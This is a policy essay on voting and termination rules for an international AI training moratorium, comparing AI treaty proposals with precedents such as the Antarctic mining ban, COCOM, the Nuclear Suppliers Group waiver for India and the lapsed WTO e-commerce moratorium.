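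*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that people do vote this way to some extent. In its laboratory experiment with groups of three and six, a large fraction of subjects under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less accurately.

Unanimity looks better in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), which extends the theory to juries that can talk before they vote or end in a mistrial. Under fairly general conditions, honest voting is then an equilibrium, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Parties to a moratorium would also talk, and they could reconsider a failed request. But unlike jurors who all want a correct verdict, rival states often lack a good reason to tell each other the truth, especially if the evidence would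 reveal how far their own research has got.

### Holdouts and the cost of deciding

The voters considered so far care only about whether a project is safe. A state might instead refuse consent because the project would help a rival, or because it wants something in return.

Suppose an exception is worth $10 billion to the applicant and costs the other four parties nothing. Under unanimity, each of the four can block it. If each demands $3 billion, the total is $12 billion and the project fails, although payments of $2 billion each would have left all five better off. Under a four-out-of-five rule, the applicant needs only three of the other parties and can leave out the one that demands the most, so the parties have to compete and the price falls.

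Selling consent is worse when the project is dangerous. A party that rightly thinks a training run is unsafe may still approve it in exchange for cheap chips or a trade deal, and the veto gives no protection in that case. Requiring written reasons for every vote would make such deals somewhat harder to hide. But a state that opposes an exception for selfish reasons can nearly always find a safety argument, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it is sincere.

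The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the general trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Let *k* be the number of voters who must agree. As *k* rises, each voter expects to lose less from decisions that the others impose, a cost *E*(*k*) that falls to zero at unanimity. Meanwhile the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, *D*(*k*), increase, and they increase steeply near unanimity because the last few voters become indispensable. The best rule minimises

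*E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should require broader agreement for decisions that could hurt its members badly. This suggests that a moratorium should use more than one rule, perhaps a majority vote to exempt a narrow medical model and a unanimous vote to exempt a general model more capable than any that exists.

*E*(*k*) leaves out the harm a refusal can do. If one party blocks an experiment that would have exposed a flaw in everyone's safety methods, all the parties suffer. This harm matters less during a strict moratorium, when delay is the whole purpose, than in ordinary politics, but it still matters for safety research, which the parties are supposed to be waiting for.

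### Who gets a vote

Unanimity protects only the people who have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues first consider a vote among the actors who could carry out the project, since they are fairly easy to identify. But this group may lean towards optimism, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to do it. A vote among the five leading AI companies would have this problem and would also exclude the billions of people the result could affect.

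One could also argue for denying some capable actors a vote. If four countries agree to respect the result and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others. Taking away its vote also gives it a reason to cooperate. A moratorium could give votes only to parties that accept inspections.

A unanimity rule blocks more safe projects as membership grows. With the same error rates as before, two independent voters would both approve a safe project 64% of the time, but twenty would all approve it only about 1% of the time. Drafters therefore have to keep the group small or, if they want many countries to have a say, set a threshold below unanimity.

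### The voting rules in AI proposals

Under the MIRI draft, the agreement is governed by an Executive Council whose members are "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions, including exceptions for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. To get such an exception, an applicant must first persuade the Director-General, who heads the technical body, that the activity is safe. Any run above 10²² FLOP also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Other countries may recommend amendments and, by invitation, attend some discussions, but they have no vote.

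With two independent vetoes, about 1% of dangerous projects and 64% of safe ones would pass, which is a reasonable balance for so small a group. The technical body would share its information on each run with both governments, which is necessary for trust but makes shared errors more likely. The draft also commits both countries to their own verification efforts, which should reduce that risk.

Scher and colleagues defend consensus by arguing that it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits. But consensus also makes the limits harder to tighten. The Director-General can lower a limit alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. A fixed limit also constrains AI less as methods improve, so a country that wants more capable AI may be able to get it without an exception, by refusing to lower the limit and waiting.

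David Dalrymple's scheme handles this better. After a discovery that saves compute, a neutral expert board can lower the thresholds by its vote alone. A run above the Horizon threshold needs a safety case that convinces a supermajority of the board, as well as the unanimous assent of the parties' representatives. This makes tightening the limits easier than loosening them, which suits a moratorium whose limits erode as such discoveries are made. However, the thresholds also rise daily on a schedule, without a vote.

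PauseAI has been wary of giving any one country a veto. The February 2025 version of its proposal called for a treaty-making process "impervious to vetoes by any single country" and left the approval of large training runs to an international agency. By April 2026, PauseAI had added a collective veto, which would let a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for instance because they objected to its instructions or values. That is sensible, because a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still be bad for everyone else.

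A collective veto amounts to a supermajority rule. If any two of five parties can block a proposal, at least four must support it. The majority required therefore depends on how many parties count as a "sufficiently large" group to block.

Other drafts rely on experts. Under Miotti's draft treaty, an international agency would adjust the thresholds and also do research on very powerful AI, so it would be setting limits on the kind of work it wanted to do itself. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which countries would pause once their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Experts can decide faster than diplomats and have less to gain from holding out. But they tend to read the same research and so make the same mistakes, and a government that strongly disagrees with their decision may ignore it.

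### Chips that need every party's key

Hardware could make a veto harder to ignore. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes "multiparty control", in which the chips for a frontier training run start working only after every party has approved the job with a cryptographic signature. Producing a party's signature requires that party's secret key, but the chip can check the signature without it.

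The same technique could enforce other voting rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that enforce rules about what they may compute, and that accept a change only if all the participants, or a large fraction of them, have signed it. This would give states a lasting say in how others use AI. That could be important for a country that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI, since it might otherwise feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it.

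A stricter version requires the parties to keep renewing their consent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would use up a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in about thirty days. Scher and colleagues suggest such a lock as an optional deterrent against leaving their proposed agreement, because the remaining parties could stop renewing a departing country's licences.

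Renewable licences would give each party much more power than a veto over exceptions. If a country's hospitals and banks depended on the chips, a rival could threaten to shut the chips down over an unrelated dispute. Few governments would accept that, so keys for individual large runs seem more realistic. Even then, if a party lost its key, no exception could be granted until the others agreed on a way to replace it, and under an all-signatures rule the missing key might be needed for that too. Requiring four of five signatures would avoid the problem.

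The technology also needs work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the approval of individual computing jobs as moderately feasible and estimates it would take two to five years. A verifier might need to see much of the developer's algorithm to know what it was approving, and existing chips would be very hard to secure against tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that for all parties to trust the devices, they would have to be open source, auditable and resistant to tampering by states. The signatures would also prove only that everybody consented, not that anybody had checked the project properly.

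### One exempt laboratory

The parties could avoid repeated votes by granting a single permanent exception. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Its members would forbid all other training runs above a suggested compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but would allow narrow systems such as fraud detection.

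MAGIC would first try to match existing models, which then meant GPT-4, using designs it could prove safe. It would slowly make its own models more capable only after it had succeeded. If it couldn't prove its models were safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. The laboratory would stay off the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks and work in separate compartments. All member countries would share in the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments.

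Giving one laboratory the decision removes the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome no longer depends on the most optimistic of several actors. With the error rate used above, the chance that a dangerous project goes ahead falls from 41% to 10%, which is still more than ten times the figure for a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about letting the tallest member of a group always decide: this removes the bias towards action but does not protect against that member's own mistakes. A laboratory that considered ten dangerous projects would have a 65% chance of approving at least one. Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a voting rule for deciding whether MAGIC's models are safe, which leaves open who inside the laboratory would decide.

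Opponents of an exempt laboratory such as MAGIC object that a dangerous AI system is dangerous no matter who builds it. If the limit is low enough to cross safely, countries will want to cross it for their own projects, and if it is high enough that crossing it could be catastrophic, MAGIC shouldn't cross it either. Opponents also doubt that anyone would trust the exempt group. People might accept a ban with no exceptions if they believe the alternative is death, but a country is unlikely to accept that a more responsible group will build the dangerous system and control it.

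Supporters can reply that the danger depends partly on how people do the work. A laboratory without competitors can spend a year on tests or abandon a promising design, which a company in a race can't easily do. Membership would also give some influence over the outcome to countries that had no hope of winning the race. This is a good answer for experiments a little above the limit. It is much weaker for superintelligence, which might defeat any containment, and MAGIC is supposed to work towards very powerful systems eventually.

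The reply doesn't fully deal with the problem of trust either. For security, Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research, so most members would have to trust the laboratory's account of its work. They also acknowledge that the laboratory's discoveries could be dangerous if they leaked. A method that achieved the same ability with a smaller model could make the largest existing models much more capable.

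The parties could instead exempt particular experiments. A safety team that needed more computing power would apply to an international body, and independent researchers would check that no smaller experiment could answer the question. The body would then provide the computing power for that experiment alone. The parties would vote more often than under MAGIC, but each proposal would be specific enough to evaluate, and a mistaken approval would allow one experiment instead of an entire research programme.

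## Unanimity rules in practice: Antarctica, export controls and nuclear trade

Governments have worked for decades under rules that let one country decide the outcome by refusing to agree, though no international body has yet had to vote on an AI training run. Depending on the rule, a single country could keep a ban in place or end it.

### The Antarctic minerals convention

In the 1980s, the countries that govern Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 observed a moratorium on mining there while they negotiated permanent rules. In June 1988 they adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, which would have allowed mining under strict conditions.

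The convention required the broadest agreement at the first stage. Before anyone could explore or mine, a commission of states had to open a particular area for a particular mineral by consensus, which meant "the absence of a formal objection". A committee of ten states, four with territorial claims in Antarctica and six without, would then rule on each application. Approval required two thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group. If all ten voted, an application needed the support of at least three claimants and four others, so two claimants could block it.

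Under the convention, prospecting required only nine months' notice, provided nobody drilled deeper than 25 metres. The MIRI draft similarly lets people carry out small training runs without permission. The convention also required broader agreement to open an area than to approve one mine within it, which fits Buchanan and Tullock's advice to require broader agreement for decisions that could do more harm.

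The convention never took effect. It required ratification by 16 of the states that had negotiated it, including all those needed to set up the committees for every part of Antarctica. The nuclear test ban treaty has a similar rule. In practice, all seven countries with territorial claims had to ratify the convention, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates ‘Wilderness’ Status for Antarctica* in May 1989. Five had signed by then, but the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, had expressed reservations on television the month before, and Australia had just announced it would not sign. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* lists 19 signatories and no ratifications.

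Australia refused to sign the convention even though it could have vetoed every mining area by itself. In the government's statement, *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, Hawke, Evans and Richardson (1989) conceded that the convention was "very much better than no protective regime". But they wanted no mining at all, and a veto protects a place only while each new government is willing to use it. The government also faced pressure at home. According to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*, the Exxon Valdez oil spill had led the opposition leader to oppose signing.

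Australia and France also lost little by refusing, because the existing moratorium ran until the convention's "timely entry into force" and their refusal kept the convention out of force. However, a country that wanted to mine could have argued after a few years that the time for "timely" entry had run out. The Australian government wanted a firmer basis for the moratorium while it tried to negotiate a complete ban.

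### Who can lift the Antarctic mining ban

It succeeded in less than two and a half years. The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol, prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The ban has no end date, but the procedure for amending it changes in 2048. Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991) described it as a ban for the next 50 years, and many people still think it expires in 2048.

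The Consultative Parties are the countries with full voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty. There were 26 when the Protocol was adopted in 1991. Until January 2048, lifting the ban requires the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, including those that have joined since 1991, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*.

After that date, any Consultative Party can demand a review conference. Article 25, which Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces, sets these conditions for lifting the ban there:

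1. A majority of all the parties to the Protocol must vote for the change, including three quarters of the 1991 Consultative Parties, which means at least 20 of the 26.
2. The change must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms.
3. Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties must then ratify it, including every one of the 26.

Each of the original 26 therefore keeps a veto under this procedure, while countries that gained a vote later do not have one. The three-quarters rule for ratification adds nothing unless the number of Consultative Parties rises above 34, because until then the original 26 make up at least three quarters.

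These vetoes can hold a determined majority to the ban for only about five years. If a conference adopts a change that has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. If a conference voted in 2048 to allow mining, dissatisfied countries could be free of the ban by about 2053, even if one of the 26 never ratified. No country can use this clause alone, because the conference must first adopt the change.

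The United States pushed for this arrangement. *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica* (Los Angeles Times) reported that in June 1991 the other 25 voting members were ready to sign, but the American delegation said it needed more time. A British minister told Parliament that the sticking point was the procedure for amending the mining ban (Hansard, 1991). The US insisted on the withdrawal clause as a condition of signing, according to a congressional committee quoted in Daily Maverick. The US thus used its veto over adopting the Protocol to weaken the veto each member would later have over changing it.

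The Protocol entered into force in January 1998, more than six years after its adoption, because all 26 parties had to ratify it. Since then the parties have repeatedly reaffirmed the ban. The consensus rule that protects the ban has also made it hard to create new protected areas, as ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* points out. Antarctica is an easy case because nobody had a profitable mine there to give up, whereas AI companies already earn large revenues from the systems a moratorium would limit.

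### Exceptions to the Cold War embargo

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. A member that wanted to sell something on the embargo list could ask for an exception, which required every member's consent.

The rules for computers closely resembled the two-tier compute limits in some AI proposals. *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a 1985 news report, describes a measure of speed called the processing data rate. Mainframes rated between 28 million and 48 million went through a 30-day COCOM procedure. A sale at or above 48 million counted as a request for a general exception, so any of the 15 members could veto it. The US Defense Department called 48 million a "red line", above which exports to the Soviet bloc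 were effectively banned, but the Commerce Department called it an informal threshold for closer scrutiny.

As ordinary computers became faster, a fixed COCOM limit on speed would have covered more and more of them, so exporters had a reason to keep asking for a higher limit. A limit on training compute, by contrast, becomes less restrictive as methods improve.

The National Academies recount that after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to adopt a no-exceptions policy. The voting rule gave it a strong position, because any member could have produced the same result alone by announcing that it would refuse every request. A unanimity rule therefore allows the strictest party to turn a ban with exceptions into a ban without them, even if no request reaches a vote.

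The United States still had reason to persuade its allies, because COCOM's decisions were not legally binding. According to a paper from the early 1980s, later released by the CIA (2008), the unanimity rule strengthened the controls when members agreed on them, but gave each country a veto over COCOM's operations when members' security and trade interests diverged. The United States could block exceptions alone, but because the rule also applied to the embargo list, it needed every ally's consent to add an item.

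By 1984 this had led to long disputes. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* reported that negotiations centred on about 100 items the United States wanted to add. An American Senate aide complained of "endless haggling about the meaning of words" that could go on for years. William Root, who had resigned from the State Department partly over export policy, blamed the American habit of opening with unrealistic demands. He thought the habit damaged American credibility and weakened the other members' export discipline, which depended on their willing agreement.

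Root had an obvious interest in defending that view, but the mechanism is plausible. A government whose requests always fail has less reason to submit the next one, and may let its companies sell the goods without asking. The veto then controls only the cases that members choose to report. An AI moratorium would need inspectors who could find undeclared training runs. Otherwise, if one party refused every exception, others might go ahead without requesting one.

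### The nuclear waiver for India

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree by consensus on rules for exporting nuclear technology. They formed the group in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. India tested again in 1998 and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the rules prevented most nuclear trade with it. In 2008 the United States asked the group, which then had 45 members, to make an exception for India.

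At a meeting on August 22, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised concerns, and almost half the members proposed a total of about 50 changes, according to the peace organisation WILPF. The six governments wanted the waiver to end trade if India tested another nuclear weapon. They also wanted it to rule out some transfers of technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. India demanded a "clean" waiver without such terms, the Arms Control Association reported.

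The group met again in September and extended the two-day meeting to a third day. By the last day only Austria and Ireland were still holding out, according to an account published by Pacific Forum (2019). President George W. Bush reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao, before the talks resumed. China had reportedly worked against the waiver behind the scenes, but its delegation did not attend that day. After three hours, the German chair announced a consensus. Squassoni (2008) wrote in *Missed Opportunity* that the group had given in to "enormous pressure" from the Bush administration.

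The existing rules favoured the countries that objected, and one objection would have been enough to keep those rules. The objectors gave way anyway because refusing the United States had consequences outside the meeting room. Countries with equal vetoes are therefore not equally able to use them. Consensus also let the objectors give way less visibly than a recorded vote would have, since a delegation that stays away doesn't have to approve anything.

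The agreement did not settle the most important issue, which was whether nuclear trade would end if India tested another bomb. The final text made no direct reference to future tests, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported, but it incorporated an Indian minister's statement on non-proliferation. The text applied "without prejudice to national positions" and required members to notify each other of their transfers. Arms Control Wonk (2008) raised the concern that Indian officials believed they would keep nuclear fuel and trade even if testing resumed, while the suppliers believed they could still cut India off. The vague wording probably helped members reach consensus, but it postponed the dispute until after any new Indian test.

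In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, by then 46 countries, revised its rules for trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology after seven years of debate. Indian media and opposition parties called this a reversal of the group's waiver for India, according to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*.

Before the waiver of September 2008, any one member could keep the restrictions on India by refusing to lift them. Afterwards, restoring them as group rules required a new consensus, which any supplier with a contract to protect could block. An AI exception would be less likely to become permanent in this way if it covered one training run, expired on a fixed date and specified what would happen if the developer broke its conditions.

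### Bans that one country can end

Unanimity rules protected restrictions in the Antarctic Protocol, COCOM and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But when a restriction needs everyone's consent to continue, any one member can end it.

The central Arctic Ocean has such a rule. Ice made fishing there impossible until recently, according to the preamble of the treaty, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*. The parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the European Union, agreed in 2018 not to let their ships fish commercially in its high seas until scientists know enough to judge whether a fishery would be viable and sustainable. According to Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*, the agreement entered into force in June 2021 for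 up to sixteen years, renewable in five-year steps. It renews automatically unless a party formally objects, so a single country could end it in 2037.

Governments adopted this ban before anyone had boats or jobs to lose, which made it much easier to accept. Automatic renewal also helps it survive, because a country that wants to end the ban in 2037 has to object openly, while one with no strong view can keep it going by doing nothing.

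In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads and streamed films. This moratorium had to be renewed by consensus every few years, so a single member could end it by blocking renewal. The last extension, agreed in 2024, was to run until the next ministerial conference or March 31, 2026, whichever came first, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*.

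The conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. Omnitrans' *WTO fails to extend customs duty moratorium on e-commerce transmissions* (2026) reported that ministers considered extending the moratorium to the end of 2030 but could not agree on how long the extension should last. The moratorium lapsed after 28 years. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) quotes the chair as saying, "We ran out of time." VATupdate's *WTO Talks in Yaounde Collapse* (2026) reports that Brazil blocked the extension because talks on agriculture had made too little progress, and GS Times' *WTO-MC14 fails to renew e-commerce moratorium* names Turkey as well.

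Brazil's reported reason was unrelated to downloads. This was classic holdout behaviour, and each renewal date gave countries another chance to do it. A holdout at the WTO could threaten the whole moratorium, whereas a country that threatens to block an exception under an ordinary unanimity rule puts only one applicant's project at risk.

The immediate damage was small. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) judged that countries were unlikely to charge duties at once because doing so is difficult in practice. Kanth's *WTO* (2026) reported that on April 2 the United States and several other countries promised each other to keep transmissions duty-free for the time being. A separate 66-member agreement on electronic commerce, covering about 70% of world trade, also rules out the duties, according to PwC's *WTO e-commerce developments* (2026).

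Restoring the general rule has been harder. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the WTO's General Council met in October 2026 without deciding on it. At the same meeting, the United States criticised the head of the WTO for formally accepting the 66-member agreement, and the European Union defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

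A group of willing countries can preserve much of a trade moratorium, because they keep duty-free trade with one another. A partial AI moratorium would achieve less. If countries with 70% of the world's AI chips stopped large training runs and the rest continued, the danger would remain, and the countries that stopped would worry about falling behind.

### How the default changes the result

To compare these cases in a simple model, suppose that five parties review a ban, that each independently has a 90% chance of wanting to keep it, and that only the voting rule varies.

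| Rule | Chance that the ban ends at this review |
|---|---|
| All five must vote to lift it | 0.001% |
| Three of five must vote to lift it | 0.9% |
| Three of five must vote to renew it | 0.9% |
| All five must vote to renew it | 41% |

When five parties decide by majority, it makes no difference whether they vote on lifting the ban or on renewing it, because one side always has at least three votes. Under unanimity, it matters a great deal, because the more votes a decision requires, the more often the parties will fail to reach it and the default will apply. If all five have to renew the ban every five years, and their views at each review are independent, the ban has only a 12% chance of surviving four reviews.

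Automatic renewal, as in the Arctic agreement, falls in between. Suppose each party has a 10% chance of not actively supporting the ban, and nine out of ten such parties are indifferent and would not object. Each party then has a 1% chance of objecting, and the chance that at least one of five objects is about 5%. If renewal required the indifferent parties' votes, some would probably ask for something in return.

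The default also affects bargaining before any vote, because a party that is content with what happens if talks fail can wait. Australia could reject the minerals convention because the existing moratorium would continue, and Brazil could let the WTO moratorium lapse. The India waiver is the exception, since the last holdouts preferred the existing rules and still gave in. Pressure from a powerful ally can outweigh the advantage of a favourable default.

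These precedents suggest that an AI moratorium should continue when its parties disagree. That would make it harder to negotiate, however, because governments are wary of commitments they can't get out of. The United States refused to sign the Madrid Protocol until it had a way out, and states would presumably want one even more from a moratorium on a technology that matters to their armies and economies. They may join only if the moratorium has a renewal date. In that case, renewing it automatically unless several parties object would be much safer than requiring a new unanimous vote.

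The default also matters for individual limits. In the MIRI draft, for example, emergency cuts lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve them. If each country has an independent 80% chance of supporting a necessary cut, the cut has a 64% chance of staying in force. If it instead remained in force until both countries voted to cancel it, that chance would be 96%. A mistaken cut would also last longer, since either country could keep it in place, but developers could make up for a delayed training run more easily than anyone could undo a dangerous one.

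## How a moratorium is suspended or ended

A default determines what happens when the parties disagree, but they also have to know what they are deciding, because "lifting the moratorium" can mean several things.

The mildest change to a moratorium is relaxing a limit. If the parties raise the ceiling on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, developers can do more, but the treaty and its inspections continue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) calls the trigger for such an increase a relaxation condition. A large enough increase would amount to termination, which ends the treaty for everyone. Suspension temporarily lifts the obligations and lets research resume, but the treaty remains in existence. Withdrawal frees one party while the others remain bound. If one party cheats, the others may have a right to suspend the treaty, even though the danger that prompted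 it hasn't passed.

Suspending a moratorium is riskier for AI than for many other activities. A fishing ban can resume after a year's suspension with most of the fish still there, but an AI model trained during a suspension will still exist afterwards, and its developers will remember how they made it.

### The rules when a treaty is silent

Most treaties have their own rules on ending. Where they don't, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) fills the gap. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), publishes the official text. The United States signed the convention in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Four articles matter most here:

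- **Article 54:** A treaty can end, or a party can leave it, in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- **Article 56:** If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, nobody may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party that may leave must give at least twelve months' notice.
- **Article 60:** A "material breach" means rejecting the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one of two parties does this, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
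- **Article 62:** A party can leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if nobody foresaw it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

Under these rules, if a moratorium had no clause on ending, one objection would be enough to keep it in force.

Article 62 would offer only a limited way out, because it covers changes the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that a party might invoke it if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members, but anyone drafting an AI moratorium today foresees that possibility. A government that wants to be free to leave if outsiders catch up should have that right written into the treaty.

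Article 60 is more dangerous to a moratorium because it lets any party suspend a treaty with respect to itself if one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". A secret attempt to train superintelligence would presumably qualify, so one violation could free every other party at once. A plausible accusation might have the same effect in practice. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and accused the United States of non-compliance.

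Deciding whether a breach happened would be slow. Except in urgent cases, a party that wants to act on a breach must allow three months for objections. If another party objects, the two sides have twelve months to find a solution. Either can then begin conciliation, and a commission has another year to produce a non-binding report. If training efficiency triples every year, a run at a fixed compute limit could by then achieve what would have taken more than nine times as much compute when the dispute began.

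A treaty's own provisions on breach override the Vienna rules, and the draft by Scher and colleagues includes such provisions. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. These responses punish the violator without releasing other countries from their obligations, which suits a moratorium better than the Vienna default.

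### How states have left earlier treaties

Finke surveyed agreements on weapons and the environment to see how they end. The table combines that survey with the treaties' own notice periods.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice needed to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | at least until the end of 1936 | two years, ending it for everyone | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then made indefinite | three months | North Korea |
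| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | unlimited | six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | unlimited | three months | nobody |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | no end date | one year, after the first four | nobody |
| START, on nuclear arsenals (1991) | 15 years, extendable by five | six months | nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | no end date | one year, after the first three | United States, twice |
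| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | unlimited | twelve months | nobody |

None of these treaties ends when the parties achieve a stated goal. An AI moratorium that ended when AI became safe enough would therefore be new in this respect.

A low number of withdrawals also doesn't prove that a treaty worked, because a state that can hide its violations has little reason to withdraw. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted that his country had violated it.

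The Washington Naval Treaty limited the tonnage of warships and the size of their guns. Members could not leave for about fourteen years, after which any of them could end the whole treaty on two years' notice without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the earliest useful moment, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Finke counts it as a relative success, although several members had broken its spirit or its terms. The treaty suggests that states may accept a long commitment they cannot leave if they know when it ends. But a clause that lets one member end a treaty for everyone is weak, because the member most eager to build will probably use it.

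The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. Either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, which ended the treaty because it had only two parties. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered the US from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The threat he cited came from outside the treaty, and a member of an AI moratorium might similarly cite a country that had never joined.

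North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under a similar clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993. The notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate, and North Korea reversed its decision before the period ended. In January 2003 it withdrew again, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Many members don't recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea to be in violation. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

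The "extraordinary events" requirement thus did little to limit withdrawal, because the departing state judged for itself whether such events had happened. The notice period mattered more, at least in 1993. An AI treaty could rule out North Korea's argument by stating that a state that cancels its notice must serve the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

### Scoring the conditions

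Finke then asks what should trigger the relaxation of a moratorium, assuming it has a compute limit like the one in the MIRI draft and that its members are the NATO countries and China. Finke scores seven options against four criteria. Accuracy means the condition is met only when the risks have fallen, even if companies try to meet it artificially and opponents try to block it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether it has been met. Sovereignty means members keep enough control to be willing to join and stay. Precedent means similar conditions have worked before.

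| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | medium | high | low | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| A global AI project exists | medium | high | low | low |
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
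| Specify the condition later | not scored | not scored | high | medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, and some are debatable. Rating the absence of incidents "medium" for accuracy seems generous. During a moratorium people would mostly be using older models, whose good behaviour reveals little about stronger ones, as Finke acknowledges. Someone who wanted to prolong the moratorium could also cause incidents deliberately. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, so zero is unrealistic and the parties would have to agree on an acceptable number.

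Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In this ranking, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. By these criteria, progress in preparedness is the strongest option, but it is also the hardest to define. It could include mathematical proofs that a system obeys safety requirements, explanations of a model's outputs in concepts people can understand, or government plans for mass unemployment. Finke considers none of these sufficient alone.

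An expert council could decide when there had been enough progress to suspend or end the moratorium. If the moratorium's members asked the council to estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, they might reject its answer because they cared about different risks or were more cautious than the experts. They would keep more control if they asked it to judge solutions to specified technical problems, but they would have to know in advance which problems mattered.

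### Five years, two more, and four months' notice

Finke's moratorium would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would approve the conditions themselves, so that the organisation couldn't impose rules that are too lax or too strict. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the moratorium by two years or end it.

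Finke's proposal is modelled on the Vienna ozone convention, which committed its members to research in 1985. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose the limits immediately and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later. That change is sensible, but the default is weak because the moratorium lapses if members disagree about whether to extend it, much as the WTO's did in 2026.

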